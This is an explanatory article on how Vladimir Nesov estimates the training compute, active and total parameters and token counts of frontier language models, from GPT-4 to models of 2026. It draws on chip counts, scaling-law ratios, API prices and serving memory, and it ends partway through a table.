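# Vladimir Nesov's estimates of frontier model training compute and parameter counts

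## The undisclosed numbers and how training compute is estimated from chips

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable language models, seldom publish their training compute, parameter counts or token counts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations) and written in the form 2e25, which means 2 followed by 25 zeros. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the model. The token count is the length of the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anyone who wants to know what a model cost to train, or how much larger the next one could be, needs at least rough values for these numbers and has to estimate them from indirect evidence.

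Vladimir Nesov is a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Nesov writes there about decision theory as well as chips, and has been publicly estimating the missing numbers since about 2024. The estimates are scattered across comment threads and short posts. Most are qualified with phrases such as "plausibly", "maybe" or "my point estimate", and the figure for a single model can change from thread to thread as Nesov finds new clues or counts differently.

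### One equation, three unknowns

A simple identity ties the three numbers together:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOPs, D is the number of training tokens, and N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token. The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change. This backward pass adds about 4 operations, because for every layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs and on its parameters, and each of those calculations is as large as the forward one. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the work of comparing tokens with one another in a long text, but this hardly matters for estimates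 that may be off by a factor of two.

Only active parameters count toward C. In a dense model, such as OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits much of each layer into separate blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to C. They still take up memory, so total parameters affect what hardware can run the model but not how much compute its training takes. When a LessWrong commenter described training compute as parameters times tokens, Nesov replied that the product needs a factor of 6 and that only active parameters count.

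Companies moved to MoE because large dense models are slow and expensive to run. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, because the chips would have to read every parameter from memory for every token. Patel and Wong put the practical limit for such a server at about 300 billion parameters.

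### From chips to compute

One equation cannot settle three unknowns, so Nesov gets C separately, from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data from each other or sitting idle after a failure. Nesov usually assumes 40% utilisation. Estimating compute from chips is useful because a company can hide a parameter count far more easily than a data centre that draws as much electricity as a small city.

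GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the starting point for the whole series. In the post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov takes about 24,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, each with a peak speed of 0.3e15 FLOP per second. Together they reach 7.2e18 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation and over three months, or 7.8 million seconds, that gives

24,000 × 0.3e15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2e25 FLOPs,

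which Nesov rounds to 2e25. The identity then yields the amount of text. With 270 billion active parameters, D is 2e25 divided by 6 × 270 billion, or about 12 trillion tokens. The model's total size, 1.8 trillion parameters, does not enter.

Very little of this comes from OpenAI. Nvidia publishes the peak speed, and the 40% is Nesov's assumption. The chip count, the training time and both parameter counts come from leaks. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, and Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software project PyTorch, wrote on 20 June that he might have heard the same. SemiAnalysis published the first full set of figures behind a paywall, in Patel and Wong's article of 10 July 2023, and the article's contents were on Twitter and Pastebin within a day. The Decoder's summary,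 *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), lists about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of roughly 111 billion each, two of them in use at a time. Those two experts account for 222 billion of Nesov's 270 billion parameters, and the rest would be in layers that every token passes through.

The same leak put the training text at about 13 trillion tokens, so Nesov's 12 trillion is a check that the leaked numbers fit together. Multiplying 6 by 270 billion by 13 trillion gives 2.1e25. A year after the leak, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gave GPT-4's compute as 2.15e25. The check is weaker than it looks because SemiAnalysis may well have reached that total by the same multiplication. If so, the chip and parameter estimates agree more because one informant was consistent than because two lines of evidence support them.

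SemiAnalysis has reported different numbers of chips. Patel and Nishball gave about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days, which would need a utilisation of 40% to 44% to reach 2.15e25. With 25,000 chips, the required utilisation would be only 32% to 35%. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, describe a cluster of about 25,000 A100s in Iowa, drawing some 19 megawatts (MW), but name GPT-3.5 as the model that OpenAI trained there. Nesov gives a range of 20,000 to 25,000. A figure of 10,000 also circulated, and Nesov pointed out that it would still be compatible with 2e25 if training had lasted six months. The training time has a little more support, since Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, also uses 90 to 100 days, though quite possibly based on the same leak.

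Nesov has one argument for his estimate of 2e25 FLOPs for GPT-4 that does not need the leaked chip count. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model of about the same ability, took 4e25 FLOPs to train. An MoE model gets more out of each operation, so GPT-4 should have needed less. The argument is sound, but it supports 1e25 or 3e25 equally well, and it still relies on the leak for the claim that GPT-4 is an MoE model.

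### The training systems after GPT-4

For later models, Nesov bases his estimates on the largest single training system at the time. A company's total chip count is a poor guide because most of the chips serve users or run small experiments. Training budgets are also a poor guide. At $2 per chip-hour, a reported $3 billion for training would pay for 300,000 H100s over six months, but no known system then had more than about 100,000, so the money must have covered many smaller runs.

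The table shows the sequence Nesov gave in 2026, based on three months of training at 40% utilisation in every case. BF16 and FP8 are 16-bit and 8-bit number formats. Nesov's list gives FP8 figures from 2024 on, and the BF16 figures beside them are based on half the FP8 speed.

| Models of | Training system | Power | FLOPs in BF16 | FLOPs in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 20 MW | 2.1e25 | not available on the A100 |
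| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 50 MW | 1e26 | 2e26 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 150 MW | 3e26 | 6e26 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium 2 Ultra | 300 MW | about 6e26 | 1.3e27 |

The evidence gets thinner towards the bottom of the table.

For the models of 2024, Nesov points to one building at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, which OpenAI probably used. He originally guessed that it held 32,000 H100s, roughly a third of the 100,000 he believed were in three buildings there. The guess has held up well. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* (2026), which relies on satellite images and company disclosures, puts the start of the first building's operation in April 2023 and its computing power at the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also date the first H100 building to 2023.

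The belief behind the guess looks less accurate, because Goodyear alone cannot have given OpenAI 100,000 H100s in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the site had the equivalent of only 58,000 in January 2025, after the second building opened, and passed 100,000 only that September, with two more buildings. Three months of training on 58,000 H100s would yield 1.8e26 FLOPs in BF16, not 3e26. To reach the table's figure for a model such as GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have had to train for longer, use FP8 or add chips elsewhere. Nesov noticed hints of both FP8 and a second location in OpenAI's announcement video.

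The figure of 100,000 H100s is better supported as a statement about the industry. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (September 2024) that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 chips that year. One of them was in Memphis, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished installing its first 100,000 H100s in early September. Nesov could compare two estimates of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3. A member of xAI's team put it at ten times that of Grok 2. A company chart placed Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4, so perhaps at 3e25, which would put Grok 3 at 3e26. 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation also produce 3e26 in three months, which just fits between September and the end of pretraining (the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text) by January 2025. xAI later doubled the cluster, but too late for the extra chips to have contributed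 much.

Nesov bases the 300 MW for 2026 on a company's total computing power, not on any one building. He estimates that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of its own at the end of 2025, and assumes that it used 300 MW for its largest pretraining run. That is enough to run either 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra chips, and both come to about 1.3e27 FLOPs in FP8, Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Chips existed on that scale, and at the end of 2024 Nesov already expected Anthropic to use an Amazon cluster of 400,000 Trainium 2 chips. But the share that went into one model is a guess, and the compute estimate would change in proportion if it was 150 MW or 500 MW.

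### The same chips in two number formats

An H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2e15 on 8-bit numbers, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data traffic. The identity C = 6 × N × D counts operations and ignores their format. A company that trains in FP8 therefore gets twice the compute out of the same chips in the same three months, and can spend it on a larger model or more text. (Nvidia's marketing also quotes 2e15 for 16-bit numbers. That speed depends on skipping zeros, which is of no use in training, and anyone who picks it up by mistake will double the estimate for no reason.)

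Patel and Nishball reported that AI companies reached utilisation of up to 40% in 16-bit training and up to 35% in FP8, so the gain in practice is about 1.75 times rather than double. Nesov uses 40% for both.

Companies also rarely disclose which format they used, though the Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in FP8. Nesov at first based his estimates for the largest American models on BF16, because he assumed nobody had yet made FP8 work at that scale. By 2026 he had switched to FP8 because of the design of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Rubin runs FP8 at 4.4 times the speed of BF16, compared with twice the speed on earlier chips, and Nvidia would be unlikely to design it that way for customers who train in 16 bits. This is a reasonable inference about where training is heading, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI did in early 2024.

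Estimates in BF16 and FP8 should be converted to the same format before they are compared, and Nesov's own estimates use both. For the generation of systems that trained GPT-4o, Nesov wrote 8e25 in one comment, 1e26 in another and 2e26 in 2026. The last figure is twice the one before it because it is in FP8 rather than BF16; the training system is the same. Nesov also gave two figures for Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI's partners were installing 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In *Slowdown After 2028* Nesov said the site could train a model of 4e27 FLOPs, and in 2026 he gave 6e27 for a model trained on a system of that size. The 4e27 was in BF16, equal to 8e27 in FP8, and assumed 3.5 months of training. The two estimates agree when both are calculated in the same format for 400,000 chips and three months.

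Comparing figures in different number formats also distorts growth rates. In the table, training compute rises about 60 times from GPT-4 (2.1e25) to the models of 2026 (1.3e27), but the rise is only about 30 times when both figures are in BF16.

### How much the answer moves

Because the formula is a product, an error in any input changes the estimate by the same proportion. Assuming four months of training instead of three raises the estimate by a third, and assuming 30% utilisation instead of 40% lowers it by a quarter. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance training run in which utilisation did drop from 40% to 30%, because a few slow chips held up all the others. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* put the ceiling on A100 utilisation at around 60%.

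For 100,000 H100s in BF16, training for 2.5 months at 30% utilization gives 2e26 FLOPs, and four months at 40% gives 4e26. Both sets of assumptions are ordinary, so any of these figures is uncertain by at least about a factor of two, even when the cluster is known. Prompted by a report that one training effort cost $3 billion, Nesov also tried eight months at 40% on the same cluster and got 8e26.

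Errors accumulate when the chip count is also in dispute, as it was for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Nesov had estimated its training compute at 1e26 FLOPs. When a reader asked for the source, he went back over the clues and found two counts of Google's TPUv4 chips, 57,000 from SemiAnalysis and 77,000 from the news site The Information. At 40% utilisation, these give 1.6e25 and 2.2e25 FLOPs a month. Nobody outside Google knew how many months the training took, so he assumed four, which gives roughly 7e25 or 9e25, and settled on 8e25.

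When Nesov has no cluster to count, he sometimes starts from the cost of training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $4 per H100-hour, with 30% utilisation in BF16, $40 million would buy 1e25 FLOPs. At $2 per hour, with 50% utilisation in FP8, $80 million would buy about 1e26. Nesov's point estimate was 4e25.

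## From training compute to active parameters and tokens

Once Nesov has C, the equation C = 6 × N × D still has two unknowns, the active parameters N and the training tokens D. A budget of 5e26 FLOPs could train 2 trillion active parameters on about 40 trillion tokens, or 500 billion on about 170 trillion. Nesov assumes that the company chose the split that gives the best predictions for its compute, known as the compute-optimal split. For a given C, the split then depends only on r, the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters.

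### The Chinchilla ratio

The standard value of r comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). For this paper, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 dense models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of the paper's three methods used nine fixed compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOPs. At each budget, DeepMind trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that all used the same compute. Plotting each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, against its size gives a U-shaped isoFLOP curve. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small to make use of all their text, and on the right because they were trained on too little text. The lowest point is the compute-optimal size for that budget.

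The best parameter count rose with compute C as C to the power 0.49 and the best token count as C to the power 0.51, so the two grow almost in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as for its earlier 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. One of the three methods had favored an even smaller model, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and found that this fit was faulty. Their corrected fit is consistent with a ratio of 20.

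If D = r × N, then C = 6 × r × N², and so

N = √(C / 6r)  and  D = √(rC / 6).

For Chinchilla, 5.76e23 divided by 6 × 20 is 4.8e21, and the square root of that is 69 billion parameters. Because of the square root, an error of a factor of four in r or C changes N by only a factor of two.

### Llama 3 and the move from 20 to 40

In July 2024 Nesov was still using a ratio of 20 tokens per active parameter. In a comment on the newly released GPT-4o mini, Nesov reasoned that the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for its first Llama 3 models would suit a model with 750 billion active parameters, trained with 7e25 FLOPs. When a reader asked whether the Chinchilla ratio still held, Nesov said that better data seemed to lower the loss without changing the ratio much, but that this "could be very wrong" because it was a generalization "from 2.5 examples".

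*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the largest Llama 3 model, came out a few days later. Meta had run its own isoFLOP experiments, with budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOPs and models of up to 16 billion parameters. Extrapolating the results to 3.8e25 FLOPs gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta built the model with 405 billion parameters. Nesov posted the new figures in the same thread and wrote that he was surprised Meta had aimed for the optimal size, because by the old ratio the model looked twice overtrained, meaning too small for the amount of text it was trained on. From then on he used 40 tokens per parameter for dense models.

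He also pointed out that the number is weak because it relies on a long extrapolation. Meta's largest experiment used about 4,000 times less compute than the final model, whereas DeepMind had extrapolated by a factor of only 200 and could compare the result with Gopher.

Meta's formula puts the optimal token count at 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is training compute in FLOPs. With these printed constants, the formula gives only 10.5 trillion tokens and about 600 billion parameters for 3.8e25 FLOPs, or 17 tokens per parameter. Getting 16.55 trillion tokens requires an exponent of about 0.538, so Meta must have calculated with more digits than it printed. A change in the exponent's third decimal place thus moves the ratio from 17 to 41. With the exponent of 0.538, the ratio is about 23 at 1e22 FLOPs, where the experiments ended, so almost all of the rise from 20 to 40 is extrapolation.

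Meta also found that isoFLOP curves get flatter around the minimum as compute grows, and decided that the exact model size was not important. This makes the size harder for outsiders to estimate, because a company that loses little by missing the optimum can easily choose another size for reasons of cost or speed.

### The adjustment for mixture-of-experts models

Unlike Llama 3 405B, most frontier models are probably not dense. For MoE models, Nesov multiplies the dense ratio by 3 at 8x sparsity (total parameters divided by active parameters) and by 6 at 30x. This gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter, respectively.

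Both factors come from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), in which Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple and MIT trained MoE models on a public collection of web text, code and encyclopedia articles. They fitted an isoFLOP curve for each combination of five budgets, from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOPs, and seven levels of sparsity. As sparsity rose, the best total size went up, the best active size went down and the loss fell. An MoE model has more capacity per operation, so it is better to use less compute on each token and train on more tokens.

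Abnar and colleagues define sparsity differently from Nesov, as the share of experts that stay inactive. This leaves out the layers that every token passes through. In their best models, 90% inactive experts corresponds to 7 to 8 times as many total parameters as active ones, and 98% corresponds to 34 to 41 times as many. These two levels are the closest to Nesov's 8x and 30x.

The paper lists the best active size for each curve, and C / 6N² gives the tokens per active parameter. The table shows the results, with the multiple of the dense ratio in brackets.

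| Budget (FLOPs) | Dense | 90% inactive (7–8x) | 98% inactive (34–41x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e19 | 46 | 88 (1.9) | 217 (4.7) |
| 6e19 | 39 | 101 (2.6) | 242 (6.3) |
| 1e20 | 39 | 81 (2.1) | 239 (6.2) |
| 3e20 | 30 | 76 (2.6) | 243 (8.2) |
| 1e21 | 20 | 74 (3.7) | no result |

Nesov's factor of 6 is a fair reading of the last column. His factor of 3 is a little high, since the average is about 2.6, though the largest budget gives 3.7. The absolute numbers are also close to his. The optimal ratio for the sparsest models was about 240 tokens per active parameter, the same as his figure. For models near 8x it was 75 to 100, compared with his 120. Using 80 instead of 120 would raise his estimates of active parameters by 22%. Scale is a larger concern, because the largest of these budgets is about a million times smaller than that of a 2026 frontier model.

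Nesov took a second pair of numbers from the same paper, and they happen to match the first pair. By his reading of the paper's chart of loss against sparsity, an MoE model at 8x sparsity does as well as a dense model trained with 3 times the compute, and an MoE model at 30x sparsity does as well as a dense model trained with 6 times the compute. He warned that many other studies understate this advantage because they train both kinds of model on the same number of tokens per active parameter, which gives the MoE model too little text.

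Later studies support the direction of the adjustment. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts at every compute budget examined. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), which uses new training runs and another definition of sparsity, also finds that the best active size falls as sparsity grows. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the compute advantage grows with both sparsity and the compute budget. A model from that line of work, with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, matched a dense model of 6.1 billion with less than a seventh of the compute. Its sparsity is about 21x, so Nesov's multiplier of 6 at 30x looks cautious. However, his estimates still rely on the one paper for the sizes of the factors in r.

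A correct ratio of tokens to parameters predicts what a company did only if the company knew the ratio. For GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOPs, a ratio of 120 gives 170 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The leaked figures were 270 billion and 13 trillion, or 48 tokens per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-4 long before Apple's experiments, so the mismatch is not surprising, but the formula is still off by a factor of 1.6 for the model with the best-known inputs.

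### Whether the ratio stays put

Nesov applies ratios of 120 and 240 tokens per parameter at every scale, up to a hypothetical 2.2e29 FLOPs in 2031. One commenter argued that he should use Farseer, a newer scaling law in which the best ratio rises with compute. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, derived it from about 1,000 dense models, using about 3 million H100-hours. Farseer lets the rate at which extra text helps depend on the size of the model, whereas the Chinchilla formula uses the same rate for every size. For models outside the fitted range, the largest with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's loss predictions were off by 0.5% on average and the Chinchilla formula's by 2.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that 20 tokens per parameter is right only around 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPs and too low above that.

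Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments stop at about 3e21 FLOPs, and that he was not taking a position on which formula describes the loss. He looks for direct measurements of the best ratio and expects it to be "somewhat stable, merely on priors". The commenter responded with a statistical test on the Farseer data. The Chinchilla formula explains over 99% of the variation, but the pattern in its remaining errors is very unlikely to be due to chance.

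The commenter is right that the Chinchilla formula is too simple, but that doesn't show that Farseer can supply a ratio for frontier models. With its coefficients as printed, Farseer's formula gives no optimal model size at Llama 3's 3.8e25 FLOPs. The predicted loss keeps falling as the model grows, even at 10 trillion parameters trained on 0.6 trillion tokens, which is absurd. Rounding in the coefficients may be the cause, but a formula this sensitive to rounding is unreliable four orders of magnitude beyond its data. Li and colleagues also point out that Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 have the high ratios that Farseer predicts. This is weak support, since companies often train small models on extra text to make them cheap to run.

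Nesov's position also has a gap, because his ratio of 40 depends on Meta's fitted ratio rising with compute, yet he stops the rise exactly where Meta stopped calculating. Continuing Meta's trend would give a dense ratio of about 54 at 1.3e27 FLOPs and 79 at 2.2e29. Since active parameters vary with the inverse square root of the ratio, this would lower his estimates of them by 14% for the largest models of 2026 and by 29% for those of 2031. In Apple's runs, however, the dense ratio fell as compute budgets grew, and the ratio for the sparsest models hardly changed. For models that exist today, this disagreement matters less than the factor-of-two uncertainty in C.

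### When the text runs out

High ratios of tokens to active parameters can require more data than is available. Nesov assumes that up to 200 trillion unique tokens are available for training, perhaps half of them text. A 2027 model trained with 6e27 FLOPs at 8x sparsity would ideally have 2.9 trillion active parameters and train on 350 trillion tokens, 1.75 times the available supply. Nesov makes up the difference equally by enlarging the model and repeating the data, each by a factor of 1.32, the square root of 1.75. The model then has 3.8 trillion active parameters and trains on the 200 trillion tokens 1.32 times over, which keeps total compute the same. Greater sparsity would make the shortage worse, because at 30x the ideal number of tokens for the same compute is 490 trillion.

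Nesov says only that a May 2026 paper "can be taken to vaguely suggest" the equal split. There are good reasons not to rely entirely on either repeating data or adding parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that each further pass over the same text teaches a model less than the one before. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) add an overfitting term to the Chinchilla formula. With a fixed stock of data, the loss it predicts gets worse beyond a certain model size, however long the training.

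Neither argument requires the two halves to be equal, and a later experiment suggests they are not. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the best use of 500 million unique tokens was to train a model of 164 million parameters on them for 5.3 passes. With unlimited text, and the study's ratio of 25 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have suited a model of 132 million parameters and 6.6 times as many unique tokens. Nesov's equal split of that shortfall would give 2.6 passes and a model of about 340 million parameters, whereas in the experiment nearly all of it went into repetition. The models tested were tiny, and the paper also discusses another 2026 formula that favors larger models and fewer passes. But if the result carries over to frontier models, Nesov's 2027 model should have closer to 3 trillion active parameters than 3.8 trillion, and his figures for later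 years are too high by more than that. His own view in 2024 was nearer to this result, since he then thought that repetition gradually raised the best ratio from 20 to 60 tokens per parameter, whereas the equal split lowers it.

### GPT-4.5, worked through

None of this affects GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which Nesov considers one of the few models close to compute-optimal size. At the end of 2024, before the release, he expected the first models from the new 100,000-chip systems to have taken 2e26 to 6e26 FLOPs. In mid-2025 he put GPT-4.5 at 3e26 in BF16 or 6e26 in FP8. He then took 5e26 as a working figure and assumed 8x sparsity:

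N = √(5e26 / (6 × 120)) ≈ 830 billion active parameters

D = 120 × 830 billion ≈ 100 trillion tokens

Total = 8 × 830 billion ≈ 7 trillion parameters

One reader found it odd that GPT-4.5 would have been trained on less text than the smaller GPT-4o. Nesov answered that this is expected if GPT-4o was heavily overtrained and GPT-4.5 was not.

The estimates of active parameters and tokens depend more on the assumed sparsity than on the compute estimate. The table keeps C at 5e26 and changes only the type of model.

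| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 1.4 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| MoE, 8x | 120 | 830 billion | 100 trillion | 7 trillion |
| MoE, 30x | 240 | 590 billion | 140 trillion | 18 trillion |

Nesov had no direct evidence for the 8x ratio of total to active parameters. It is near the 6.7x in the leaked GPT-4 figures, and he thought GPT-4.5 could not plausibly be as sparse as the Chinese open-weight models of 2025. The compute is also uncertain. With the 1.8e26 FLOPs that Goodyear alone could have supplied, the model would have 500 billion active and 4 trillion total parameters.

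By 2026 Nesov had settled on FP8 and 6e26 FLOPs, which raised the estimate slightly, to 900 billion active parameters, 110 trillion tokens and 7.2 trillion total parameters. But he had also begun to doubt the estimate. In late 2025 he had predicted that OpenAI would soon release a version of the model with extensive reasoning training, once it had enough of Nvidia's new 72-chip racks to run such a large model cheaply. The racks arrived, but OpenAI "for some reason" did not release that version.

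His other doubt concerns speed. Before those racks were available, OpenAI would have had to spread 7.2 trillion parameters over about five servers of eight chips each. Reading the parameters from memory would take at least 68 milliseconds per pass through all five. Even if the model produced three tokens on each pass, it could not exceed 44 tokens per second. If GPT-4.5 was faster, Nesov wrote, "maybe it was actually smaller". If the two conflict, the speed limit deserves more weight than the 7 trillion estimate, because the limit follows from the hardware and the estimate depends on a guess about what OpenAI wanted. Meta's flat curves suggest that OpenAI could have built a considerably smaller model with little loss in performance.

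## Estimating model size from prices and memory

Unusually, OpenAI seems to have designed GPT-4.5 to make the best predictions possible with its training compute. A model for hundreds of millions of users also has to be cheap to run, and the compute-optimal formula ignores the cost of running it. Processing an input token takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter, so halving the active parameters halves the cost of processing a prompt. A company pays for training once but pays for serving with every token, so it can save money by overtraining a smaller model. Nesov trusts the formula only for the largest model a company has trained at a given time. For other models, he corrects the formula's estimates using API prices, which companies charge developers per token, and the memory of the machines that run the models.

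### GPT-4o's price

Nesov made the price argument in early 2025, in comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $2.50 for GPT-4o, although both models had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. Nesov thought this strongly suggested that GPT-4.5 was compute-optimal and GPT-4o was overtrained.

Nesov assumed that GPT-4o took 1e26 FLOPs to train, or three months on 32,000 H100s, which would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. With his ratios of 120 and 240 tokens per parameter, the optimal model would have 370 billion active parameters at 8x sparsity or 260 billion at about 30x, trained on 45 to 65 trillion tokens. He then compared GPT-4o's price with that of Llama 3 405B, which cost $5 per million input tokens. GPT-4o cost half as much, so he estimated that it had half the active parameters, about 200 billion. He lowered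 this to about 100 billion because companies that host Llama probably earn slimmer margins than OpenAI, though he had no figures for either margin.

A model with 100 billion active parameters is about a third of the optimal size. To use the same compute, it needs about three times the optimal number of tokens, so its ratio of tokens to parameters is about ten times the optimum. Nesov calls this 10x overtraining and estimates that it wastes half the compute, so a compute-optimal model trained with 5e25 FLOPs would perform about as well. But that model would have twice as many active parameters and cost twice as much per input token. By this estimate, OpenAI used an extra 5e25 FLOPs of training compute, worth $70 million, to save 2e11 FLOPs on every token it served. The extra training would pay for itself after about 250 trillion tokens, a plausible volume for a product with hundreds of millions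 of users.

The Chinchilla formula gives a slightly milder penalty for overtraining. It adds one term that shrinks as parameters grow and another that shrinks as tokens grow, and the two are about equal at the optimum. With exponents of 0.35, close to those in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, 10x overtraining raises the first term by 50% and lowers the second by 33%. Their sum rises by 8%, which gives the same loss as a compute-optimal model trained with 0.64 times the compute. Nesov reached a similar figure for DeepSeek-V3, which he considered 10 to 20 times overtrained. The model took 5e24 FLOPs to train, and he thought an optimal one would have needed about 3e24.

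### A wrong token count and a doubtful budget

In his comment, Nesov originally estimated that GPT-4o was trained on 45–65 trillion tokens of text. Josh You, a data analyst at the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that 6 × 100 billion × 65 trillion is only 3.9e25 FLOPs. Nesov agreed that he had given the figures for a compute-optimal model and corrected them to 135–190 trillion. He also raised his estimate of the unique text available from 15–20 trillion tokens to 25–40 trillion, which OpenAI would have repeated about five times. He expected almost no loss of quality from that much repetition.

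You's doubts extended to the estimate of 1e26 FLOP, because OpenAI was short of chips and a GPU-hour on a large cluster may have been worth far more to it than $2. Companies heavily overtrain small models such as Llama 3 8B, but overtraining a model that small costs little. In You's view, better post-training and other innovations were a more natural explanation for GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4. You's general objection was to inferring what went into one model from a budget the company might have had at the time.

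Nesov replied that Microsoft had more than 150,000 H100s at the end of 2023, so 30,000 for a flagship model was a modest request, especially with months of notice. He added that saving on training would have left OpenAI with a worse model or one that cost more to serve. He said his estimate relied on the size of the training system and on frontier compute growing fourfold a year, and that he had mentioned a reported $3 billion budget only to show that $140 million was small.

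This shows that OpenAI could afford the run and had a reason to do it, but You's objection still stands, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. The objection affects the estimated token count more than the estimated model size. If OpenAI used only 3.9e25 FLOPs, the price still suggests 100 billion active parameters, but the model would have been trained on 65 trillion tokens, making it three to five times overtrained.

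In his 2026 post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov uses the FP8 figure of 2e26 FLOPs, which would mean more than 300 trillion training tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. He supposes that GPT-4o may be only as good as a compute-optimal model trained with 6e25 FLOPs, a larger penalty than the factor of two he gave before.

### How closely prices follow size

GPT-4.5's price does not fit the method well. If GPT-4.5 was a compute-optimal model trained with 3e26 FLOPs and GPT-4o was 10x overtrained, GPT-4.5 would have about five times as many active parameters and should have cost about five times as much, but it cost 30 times as much. Nesov suggested that up to a factor of four could come from a higher margin on GPT-4.5 and better optimisation of GPT-4o. He attributed the rest to uncertain demand, since a model with few users costs more per token to serve, and added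 that GPT-4o might be even more overtrained than he had assumed. Any of these explanations could be true, but together they have to account for a factor of about six, which is more than the difference in size explains.

Nesov also believes that several models changed price while keeping the same base model, meaning the network as pretraining left it.

| Models that share a base, according to Nesov | Earlier input price | Later input price |
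|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5.1 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 | $1.75 | $2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.0, then Opus 4.5 | $15 | $5 |

For the first pair, he has evidence beyond the price. A reader charted the models' accuracy by date, and the curves were similar. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, his thread of short posts, Nesov took this as strong evidence that the models share a base. He is less sure of the second pair and suggests that GPT-5.4 costs more because it accepts longer prompts. Another reader disputed the third pair, pointing out that Opus 4.5 is faster as well as cheaper than Opus 4, which suggests a smaller model. Nesov attributes the difference to hardware, saying that in early 2025 Anthropic did not yet have enough of the Amazon machines for which it had designed Opus 4.

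If he is right about these pairs, a price can change by a factor of three while the model's size stays the same. With an error that large, GPT-4o could have anywhere from 30 to 300 billion active parameters, and at the upper end it would hardly be overtrained.

### Half the memory

Nesov uses input prices to estimate active parameters and memory to estimate total parameters. At each step of generating an answer, the chips read the parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the request. Requests that run together share the cost of reading the parameters, but each has its own cache. When the parameters fill most of the memory, few requests fit beside them, so the parameter cost per request is high. Once the parameters take up less than half of the memory, most of the cost comes from the caches, and shrinking the model further saves less.

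Nesov therefore takes half the memory of one scale-up system, a group of chips linked tightly enough to work almost as one, as the limit for efficient service:

total parameters ≤ (memory / 2) / bytes per parameter

A parameter takes one byte in FP8 and half a byte in the 4-bit format FP4.

| Model | Assumed system | Memory | Limit in FP8 | Nesov's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 320 billion | 300–900 billion |
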